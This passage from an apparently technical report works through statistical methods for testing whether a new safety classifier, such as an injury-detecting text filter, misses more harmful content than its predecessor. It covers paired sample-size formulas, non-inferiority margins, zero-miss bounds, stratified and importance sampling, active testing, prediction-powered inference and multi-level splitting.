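where $\delta$ is the change to detect and $d$ is the share of examples that are discordant. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

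If the injury filter's true baseline FNR is 2 in 2,447, and the new filter catches half the injuries that the old one missed, then for the FNR to double, the new filter must miss three injuries per 2,447 positives that the old one caught. That makes four discordant pairs per 2,447, so $d$ = 0.163% and $\delta$ = 0.082%. The formula then gives about 19,200 positives. At a base rate of 2.4%, finding that many takes about 785,000 random snippets, or 1.57 million labels if two people read each one.

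The number of positives needed depends heavily on the assumed overlap. It would be 9,600 if the new filter repeated all of the old misses and 28,800 if it repeated none, in which case comparing the filters on the same examples would not reduce the number needed. The size of the rise matters even more, as this table shows for a new filter that catches half of the old misses.

| FNR rises from 0.08% to | Positives needed | Random snippets needed |
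|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 57,600 | 2.4 million |
| 0.16% | 19,200 | 785,000 |
| 0.25% | 7,200 | 294,000 |

It is much easier to test for a rise in false positives. If a tenth of harmless snippets were discordant, a sample of about 7,800 harmless snippets would be enough to detect a one-percentage-point rise in the FPR.

These figures are for detecting a rise. A developer running a non-inferiority test also needs to know how likely a new filter is to pass if it is as good as the old one. Suppose the new filter catches half of the positives the old one missed, but misses an equal number that the old one caught. With a margin of 0.08 percentage points, Tango's test then needs roughly 13,600 positives to give the new filter an 80% chance of passing. With fewer, an equally good filter will often get an inconclusive result.

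Kotawala applied the paired formula to 40 comparisons between five language models on four public benchmarks. The unpaired test needed more examples than the paired test in every comparison, with a median of 2.15 times as many. Kotawala then checked the method by drawing samples of the recommended size from the real results of three comparisons. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of those samples. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes paired data.

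In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These included all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less, and none with gaps of more than five. This standard is stricter than significance, because a result is significant if it is 1.96 standard errors from zero, but a test has 80% power only for differences of at least 2.8 standard errors. For the gap whose p-value fell on either side of 5%, the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect it reliably.

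Kotawala also describes an easy way to get the sample size wrong. Many calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, so a user may multiply their answer by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with $\rho = 0.3$, a standard textbook formula and two widely used programs give 736 examples per model, which the adjustment reduces to 515. The correct number is 1,028. The original 736 is correct for each of two separate samples, but the adjustment ignores the fact that a paired difference contains the variation of both models.

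The value of $\delta$ should be based on the size of rise that would matter, not on the test result. Using the injury filter's observed change of zero as $\delta$ would give an infinite sample size, which doesn't help determine how large a useful test must be.

### Tests with no misses

Sometimes the developer wants to show that the new filter's FNR is below a fixed ceiling, whatever the old filter's was. If the new filter misses none of $n$ positives, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives the 95% interval as 0 to $3/n$. With 3,000 positives and no misses, the interval's upper limit is 0.1%.

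The rule holds because, if the true FNR is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses among $n$ positives is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Even if the injury filter had caught all 2,447 positives, an FNR of 0.12% would still have been possible. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the filter would have to catch 30,000 positives without a miss, and finding that many would take about 1.2 million random snippets.

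A good filter can easily fail such a test. If its true FNR is 0.05%, half the ceiling, it has only a 22% chance of classifying 3,000 positives without a miss. A larger test can allow a few misses, so a good filter is more likely to pass.

| Misses allowed | Positives needed to show an FNR below 0.1% | Chance that a filter with a true FNR of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
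| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |

Developers have to fix the number of allowed misses before the test starts. A developer who allows none, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,750 gives the filter a second chance to pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

### Error bars for small evaluations

Similar problems arise in testing language models, where researchers often publish scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting standard errors, comparing models question by question, and calculating the required sample size beforehand. In one example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, so new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Miller also found that the standard error can be more than three times as large when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions.

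Miller's formula accounts for random variation between repeated answers to the same question, which most classifiers don't have. A language model asked to judge a message may answer differently each time, and averaging several answers reduces this variation. In an example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13 points to under 8. Repeated runs don't lower it for a filter that always gives the same text the same score.

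Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this approach for evaluations with thousands of questions but show that it fails for small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly. For a single model, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with an initial assumption about plausible rates. When they compared two models on the same few questions, only the Bayesian methods came close to the stated confidence level.

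A filter for rare events can have this problem even with thousands of examples. If the injury filter's true FNR is 2 in 2,447, the textbook 95% interval would contain that rate in only about 86% of repeated tests, mostly because one test in seven would have no misses and so give an interval of zero width. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues spread the true accuracy evenly between 0 and 100%, so most of them involve errors that are much more common.

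Bayesian intervals also need care. The usual starting assumption is that every FNR from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is hard to believe of a working filter. With two misses in 2,447, it gives an average estimate of 0.12%, about 50% higher than the observed 0.08%. Overestimating the FNR is cautious when assessing a single filter, but the developer should check whether the result of a comparison depends on the starting assumption.

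### Setting the margins

The margin should reflect the harm that extra errors would do. Take a filter that handles a million messages a month, of which 2.4% are harmful. A rise of $\Delta_{\text{FNR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{FPR}}$ in the two error rates adds a monthly cost of

$$24{,}000\,\Delta_{\text{FNR}}\,c_{\text{miss}} + 976{,}000\,\Delta_{\text{FPR}}\,c_{\text{alarm}},$$

where $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{alarm}}$ are the costs of one miss and one false alarm. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the developer can accept harm equal to about 5,000 extra false alarms a month from each kind of error. The FPR may then rise by about 0.5 points, which adds 4,880 false alarms. The FNR may rise by only 0.02 points, which adds about five misses.

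The FNR and FPR should have separate margins. A margin of one percentage point may be reasonable for the FPR, but it would allow the injury filter's FNR to rise from 0.08% to 1.08%, about 13 times as high.

The right margin may also require a larger test set than is practical. With a margin of 0.02 points, and the same assumptions about repaired misses as before, an equally good filter would need about 167,000 positives for an 80% chance of passing, which means sampling nearly seven million random snippets. Widening the margin to suit the available test set would defeat the purpose of the test. It's better to report the interval and call the result inconclusive, or to find a more efficient way of sampling, which the next section covers.

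Choosing a margin often involves guesswork, and researchers should say so. *A non-inferiority study comparing head-mounted and console-based virtual reality*, a small trial of training for robotic surgery, set its margin at 20 points, the smallest step on the scoring scale. Although earlier work had found that a difference of this size could separate novices from experts, the study calls the margin provisional.

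A classifier should have to pass the tests for both error rates. Otherwise a developer could pass the FNR test by lowering the threshold, which flags more positives and negatives alike. Tango likewise says that equivalence between medical tests should cover both sensitivity (the share of positives caught) and specificity (the share of negatives left alone).

Requiring a filter to pass both tests does not increase the risk of approving a bad one. A filter whose FNR has risen by the full margin must still pass the FNR test, so its chance of approval is at most about 2.5%. But a good filter is more likely to be rejected. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the power of each test to 90% increases the chance of passing both to 81%, but takes about a third more examples.

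### Many subgroups and many releases

An overall error rate can hide a rise in errors on one kind of text, as with the prompt-injection detector that began to flag nearly half of all harmless Wikipedia passages. Developers therefore have good reason to test subgroups separately, but if they test 20 subgroups at the 5% level and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference by chance alone.

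The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 40 tests, Kotawala calculates that this multiplies the number of examples required by 2.11. In the benchmark study, it increased the number of comparisons without enough data from 11 to 14.

This correction reduces the risk of falsely claiming a difference, but it also makes real harm harder to find. A non-inferiority test in which every subgroup must pass needs no correction, for the same reason as with the two error rates. However, a good filter with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 subgroups would have only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. Splitting the injury filter's positives into 20 equal groups would leave about 122 in each. Even with no discordant pairs, the interval for each group would extend about three percentage points on either side of zero.

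It therefore seems best to choose a few important subgroups in advance, collect enough examples of each, and require the classifier to pass in all of them. The developer can still check the other subgroups for large rises and retest any suspicious one on newly labelled examples.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose a new filter is exactly as bad as the margin allows, and its developer keeps making small changes and testing again on fresh data until a version passes. If the changes don't improve the filter, its chance of approval is 2.5% with one test but 12% with five. Reusing the same test set also risks fitting the filter to that set.

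Checking the results as labels arrive, and stopping as soon as they look good, also raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. To avoid this, the developer can plan a small number of checks and divide the allowed chance of a wrong conclusion between them. With two checks, this takes about a fifth more examples to keep the same power at the final check. The developer can also use an anytime-valid test, whose threshold is strict enough to remain valid however often they check. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that this multiplied the required number of examples by 2.15.

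Small rises can add up even if every test gives the right answer. If the developer compares each release only with the one before, and each raises the FNR by 0.05 percentage points, every release will be within a margin of 0.08 points, but the FNR will be half a point higher after ten releases. To prevent this, the developer should also compare every release with one fixed earlier version, on the same recent inputs, and keep the margin for that comparison unchanged.

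## Measuring rare errors with fewer labels

Detecting a doubling of the injury filter's FNR would take about 785,000 random snippets, and nearly all of them would contain no injury to miss. A developer can learn more from each label by choosing which inputs to label, using information that needs no human work, such as the classifier's score, the old and new classifiers' decisions, or another model's guess at the label. All of these methods work badly when a classifier is confidently wrong, and adversarial training could make it confidently wrong on inputs where it wasn't before.

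### Sampling by score

Suppose a filter accepts 750,000 out of a million messages. Of the accepted messages, 50,000 score close to the threshold, and 100 of those (0.2%) are positives that the filter missed. The other 700,000 score much lower, and only seven of them (0.001%) are missed positives. The developer knows neither rate and can label 10,000 messages.

With a random sample, the developer will probably find one or two misses. Each stands for 75 in the full set, so the estimate will usually be 75 or 150, and it will often be zero. If the developer instead takes 8,000 labels from the messages near the threshold and 2,000 from the rest, the 8,000 will turn up about 16 misses. This is stratified sampling, and the estimated total is

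$$\hat{M} = \sum_k N_k\,\frac{m_k}{n_k},$$

where group $k$ has $N_k$ messages, of which the developer labels $n_k$ and finds $m_k$ misses. Each label counts as one over its sampling probability, so a miss near the threshold counts as 6.25 and a miss elsewhere as 350.

The standard error falls from 89 misses to 55, but the developer will usually underestimate it. In 49 tests out of 50, the 2,000 labels from the low-scoring group include no misses, and the estimate is about 100, give or take 23. In the remaining test, they include one miss, which raises the estimate by 350.

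The upper bound on misses is higher than with a random sample. By the rule of three, 2,000 labels without a miss still allow a miss rate of up to 0.15%, which is 1,050 misses in the low-scoring group alone. With a random sample of 10,000, the upper bound would have been about 360 misses in total if the sample contained one miss, and about 470 if it contained two. The 8,000 labels near the threshold make the estimate more precise, but they don't measure the miss rate among messages scored far from it.

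Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, set out the split that gives the smallest standard error. The number of labels for each group should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors within it:

$$n_k \propto N_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)},$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate in group $k$. In the example, this gives about 5,000 labels to each group. The standard error is then 43, and the bound for the low-scoring group falls to 420, so the 8,000/2,000 split was worse on both counts. A message near the threshold is 200 times as likely to be a miss, but because of the square root it should be only about 14 times as likely to get a label.

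Nobody knows $r_k$ beforehand. Kumar and Raj suggest labelling a small pilot sample from each group, estimating the error rates, and using those estimates to divide up the remaining labels. In their experiments on classifier accuracy, stratified methods reduced the variance of the estimate by over 65% in several cases. But when misses are very rare, a pilot of 1,000 labels from the low-scoring group would almost certainly contain none, so the formula would give that group no more labels. It is safer to assume a pessimistic rate for any group where the pilot contains no misses.

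Importance sampling does without groups and gives each input its own chance of selection, based on its score. In their 2026 paper on monitoring, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine the two. They divide the inputs into groups, for example by predicted class, and favour uncertain inputs within each group. With $w_j$ for group $j$'s share of all inputs, $q_i$ for the chance of picking input $i$ on each draw from its group, and $z_i$ equal to 1 if the classifier got it wrong, the estimated error rate is

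$$\hat{\epsilon} = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}_j}\frac{z_i}{N_j\,q_i}.$$

The table gives some of their results as relative efficiencies. A value of 6 means that random sampling would need about six times as many labels for the same precision.

| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Groups only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary business data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
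| MNIST digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | 200 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The combined method's efficiency ranged from 1.4 to 9.3 across the highlighted settings, with the largest gains where errors were rarest. With 2,500 labels on the proprietary data, though, sampling by score alone did slightly better. On the breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did no better than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly. These figures are for overall error, and the lowest error rate among them is more than 100 times the share of injuries among the snippets that the injury filter accepted. They support the method but don't predict how many labels it would save when measuring an FNR.

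Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, worked on something closer, image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data. They estimated F1 with a sampling rule that Sawade and colleagues had derived in 2010, which also covers the FNR. If $p(x)$ is the chance that input $x$ is a positive, the best sampling probability is

$$q(x) \propto \begin{cases} \text{FNR}\cdot\sqrt{p(x)} & \text{if the classifier flagged } x,\\ (1-\text{FNR})\cdot\sqrt{p(x)} & \text{if it did not.}\end{cases}$$

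When the FNR is small, nearly all the labels should go to inputs that the classifier did not flag. If 2.4% of the million messages are positives, the rule assigns about 700 of the 10,000 labels to flagged messages, 4,700 to accepted messages near the threshold and 4,600 to the other accepted messages. The labels for flagged messages help estimate the total number of positives, which is the denominator of the FNR.

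The rule requires $p(x)$, and a classifier's raw score is often a bad estimate of it. Poms and colleagues therefore use the labels collected so far to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities, use those probabilities to choose the next batch to label, and repeat. Their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing ones. With 100 labels, it estimated F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. Labels chosen for one model also worked reasonably well for similar models, at most doubling the mean squared error, so a developer could reuse labels chosen for an old filter to test its replacement.

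One of their shortcuts would be dangerous when testing a safety filter. They at first sample only from the highest-scoring inputs, then widen the range with each batch. They acknowledge that this may miss false negatives, and accept a small bias in exchange for much lower variance. That is reasonable for F1, but it means positives with very low scores cannot be selected, a flaw shared by keyword search.

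Even with proper weights, sampling by score can make the worse of two filters look better. Suppose adversarial training fixes half of the 100 misses near the threshold but raises the number among the other 700,000 messages from seven to 100. The total rises from 107 to 150. With the 8,000/2,000 split, the developer finds about eight misses near the threshold and has a three in four chance of finding none elsewhere. If none are found elsewhere, the estimate for the new filter is about 50, compared with about 100 for the old one, so adversarial training seems to have halved the misses. The estimates would be right on average over many tests, but the developer runs only one. With 5,000 labels for the low-scoring group, the chance of finding none of its misses falls to about half.

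### Labelling only the disagreements

A developer who only needs to know whether the new filter is worse than the old one can leave out most inputs altogether. Let $P$ be the number of positives, and suppose both filters miss $B$ of them. The new filter also misses $n_{\text{new}}$ positives that the old one caught, and catches $n_{\text{old}}$ that the old one missed. Then

$$\text{FNR}_{\text{new}} - \text{FNR}_{\text{old}} = \frac{B + n_{\text{new}}}{P} - \frac{B + n_{\text{old}}}{P} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{P}.$$

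Misses that both filters share cancel out. As in a silent trial, the new misses and new catches are all among the inputs that only one filter flagged, so labelling those inputs is enough to calculate the numerator. The same labels give the change in the number of false alarms, because harmless inputs that both filters flagged cancel out too.

A rough estimate of the denominator $P$ is enough. About 9% of the injury filter's flags were correct, so labelling 2,000 random flagged snippets would estimate the number of positives to within about 7%. An error of that size would change a rise of 0.08 points by less than 0.01 points.

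If the old and new injury filters disagreed on a tenth of the 785,000 snippets, people would have to read only about 78,500 to have the same chance of detecting a doubled FNR as if they read them all. Both filters' thresholds have to be final before the reading starts, since moving either one creates new disagreements without labels.

Wrong labels matter more here because there are so few real changes. In that example, a doubling would mean about 24 newly missed injuries and eight newly caught ones, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. If labellers wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless snippets as injurious, they would add about 39 spurious injuries to each count. These cancel on average, but the added noise would make the same difference only about 1.5 standard errors. Rechecking the roughly 110 disagreements labelled injurious would remove most of the noise, provided the reviewers don't know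 which filter flagged which snippet.

Unlike discrepant analysis, this method treats both filters alike and gives only the difference between them, not either filter's absolute error rates.

The absolute FNR and the proportional change both remain unknown. If both filters miss ten other injuries, 24 new misses and eight repaired ones raise the total from 18 to 34, nearly double. If both miss 1,000 others, the total rises from 1,008 to 1,024, an increase of under 2%. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to label a sample of the snippets that both filters accept, and the rule of three applies again to that sample.

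Medical researchers face the same limit when the reference test is a biopsy, which doctors can't ethically perform on everyone who screens negative. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* describes a "paired screen-positive" design, in which everyone takes both screening tests but only people with at least one positive result get the reference test. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) compare this kind of study to case-control studies, which can show how much a factor multiplies a risk but not how large the risk is. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) adapts confidence intervals and sample-size formulas to such studies and applies them to a comparison of two versions of the Pap test for cervical cancer.

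The usual result of such a study is a ratio of true positive rates:

$$\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{new}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\text{positives that the new test flags}}{\text{positives that the old test flags}}.$$

The unknown total of positives cancels out of this ratio, so no one needs to estimate it. The ratio is useful for screening tests that miss a large share of cases, but it is too insensitive for a filter that catches almost everything. If the injury filter's FNR doubled from 0.08% to 0.16%, the ratio would fall only from 1 to 0.9992, so the difference in FNR is the better figure to report.

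Another measure, the number of extra false positives per extra true positive, is easier to use in a decision when a new test catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* calculates this ratio and gives a confidence interval for it. Suppose a new filter catches ten more harmful messages than the old one and wrongly flags 8,000 more harmless ones, or 800 extra false alarms per extra catch. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the new filter is slightly better. But the ratio depends on the base rate. If harmful messages were half as common, it would be about 1,600, and the old filter would be better.

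A method that ecologists use to count animals could be used to estimate, from two filters' disagreements, how many positives both miss. Böhning and Patilea (2008) apply it to diagnostic tests in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*. Its simplest form is the calculation used earlier for injuries that both labellers overlooked, and it also assumes independent mistakes. For the injury filter's baseline and final classifier, it gives 1 × 1 / 2,444, or 0.0004 shared misses, but the labels show that both missed one injury, the mention of an old teacher. One example is weak evidence, but two versions of a filter share most of their training data and have the same architecture, so they will tend to miss the same things, and this method will greatly underestimate their shared misses.

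Developers often have some labels, for example from user complaints, and may want to add them to the test. Alonzo treats partial verification as a missing-data problem, in which the reason labels are missing matters. If the decision to label an input depended only on recorded facts, such as its score or the two filters' decisions, weighting can correct for the missing labels. But complaints depend on whether the message was harmful, which is unknown for the unlabelled messages. So complaints are useful for finding misses but should not be included in the estimate.

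### Active testing

Active testing chooses the inputs one at a time and uses each new label to improve the next choice. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, select each input with a probability proportional to the loss they expect on it. The expected loss comes from a surrogate, a separate model that predicts what the label will be. With $N$ inputs and $M$ labels, the estimated average loss is

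$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m-q_m}{q_m}.$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th input chosen, $q_m$ is the probability of choosing it at that step, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is its probability in a random draw from the inputs still unlabelled. Under random sampling every weight $v_m$ is 1. An input gets a weight below 1 if the surrogate made it more likely to be chosen than in a random draw, and above 1 if the surrogate made it less likely. To estimate an FNR, the developer would set the loss to 1 for a missed positive and 0 for anything else, then divide the result by the share of inputs that are positives.

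Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

The simplest surrogate is the classifier's own uncertainty, but Kossen and colleagues advise using it only as a last resort. For one network trained on only 250 pictures of clothes, it gave worse estimates than random sampling. On CIFAR-100, it underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude. These were the network's confident mistakes, which contribute most to the average loss but are almost never selected by this method.

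A surrogate helps more if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. For the network trained on 250 pictures, the best surrogate was a random forest, which takes much less compute. In another test, five small networks together worked better than a single larger one. Redwood trained 25 candidate models for each version of its injury filter, and these could have served as a group of surrogates without further training. But they all started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, so a different type of model might have helped reveal more of the errors they shared.

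Kossen and colleagues also give every input a minimum chance of selection. If a developer with 10,000 labels spreads 1,000 of them evenly over 750,000 accepted messages, no miss can count as more than about 750 misses. This limits how much a single label can affect the estimate, but the developer will probably find no confident misses with those 1,000 labels unless the accepted messages contain hundreds.

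Active testing can also measure the difference between two filters, in what is called active comparison. The ideal probability of selecting an example is then proportional to the size of the difference between the filters' losses on it. That difference is zero wherever the filters agree, so ideally all the labels go to examples on which they disagree, and among those, to the likely positives.

### Predictions from another model

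A language model can label every accepted message cheaply, but treating its answers as correct would carry its mistakes into the estimate. Prediction-powered inference uses people to correct the model's total. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine it with active testing. With a plain random sample, their estimator becomes

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \ell_i \;-\; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \tilde{\ell}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{\ell}_i\right),$$

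where $\ell_i$ is the loss according to people, $\tilde{\ell}_i$ is the loss according to the model, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose the model marks 120 of the 750,000 accepted messages as misses, and people label a random 10,000 of them. With $\lambda = 1$, if people and the model agree on all 10,000, the estimate is 120 misses. If people instead find one miss that the model overlooked, the estimate rises by 75, to 195. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the model is.

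A bad model can still increase the variance. At the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimate without the model and the correction. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest fixing $\lambda$ at 1 or, more cautiously, ½. These values are sensible if the model's losses vary about as much as the true ones, which is unlikely for rare misses. Suppose a model finds all 107 real misses but also wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless messages, or about 750, as misses. The variance is then seven times the variance without the model at $\lambda = 1$, and twice as large at $\lambda = ½$. The best value is about ⅛, which reduces the variance by only an eighth. The developer can estimate $\lambda$ from the labels as they arrive, but a sample with one or two misses gives a very poor estimate.

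Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also change which inputs to label, favouring those where the true loss probably differs from what the model's prediction implies. On tabular and image data, their method gave more accurate estimates and narrower confidence intervals than earlier methods. Those intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation that is unreliable with so few misses. If the language model and the filter both overlook the same subtle injuries, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none of them, and the interval will be narrow and too low.

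### Rare-event simulation

Ziegler and colleagues suggest another possibility for filters that almost never fail, a method called adaptive multi-level splitting. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a way to generate random inputs and a score $s(x)$ that measures how close the network is to failing on input $x$, with failure at zero or above. The method breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones:

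$$\Pr\big(s(x) \geq 0\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s(x) \geq L_k \,\big|\, s(x) \geq L_{k-1}\big),$$

where the levels $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to zero. In practice, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 random inputs and compute $s$ for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the next level.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again, and make many small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes its score below the level.
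4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each step.

Six steps that each keep a tenth of the inputs correspond to a failure rate of one in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had proved that the network could violate 172 of the 500 safety properties they tested. Random sampling with ten billion inputs found no violation for eight of those 172, while multi-level splitting found violations for all of them, typically in about three seconds instead of three minutes.

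They also used the method to track a handwritten-digit classifier as it was trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network became more robust to changes of 0.2, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The training had apparently weakened the network against these larger changes, and a test concentrated on the old weaknesses would miss this kind of shift.

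The method is hard to apply to the injury filter because a program must recognise failures without a person's help. It can do this for images because a slightly altered image keeps its label. A story sentence counts as a failure only if the filter accepts it and it describes an injury, so a person would have to judge whether a huge number of intermediate sentences describe injuries. A second model could replace the person, but the method would then measure how often the two models disagree rather than how often the filter fails. The search also reaches failures through near-failures. If the filter confidently accepts an unusual description of an injury but handles all similar sentences correctly, the scores don't guide the search towards that failure.
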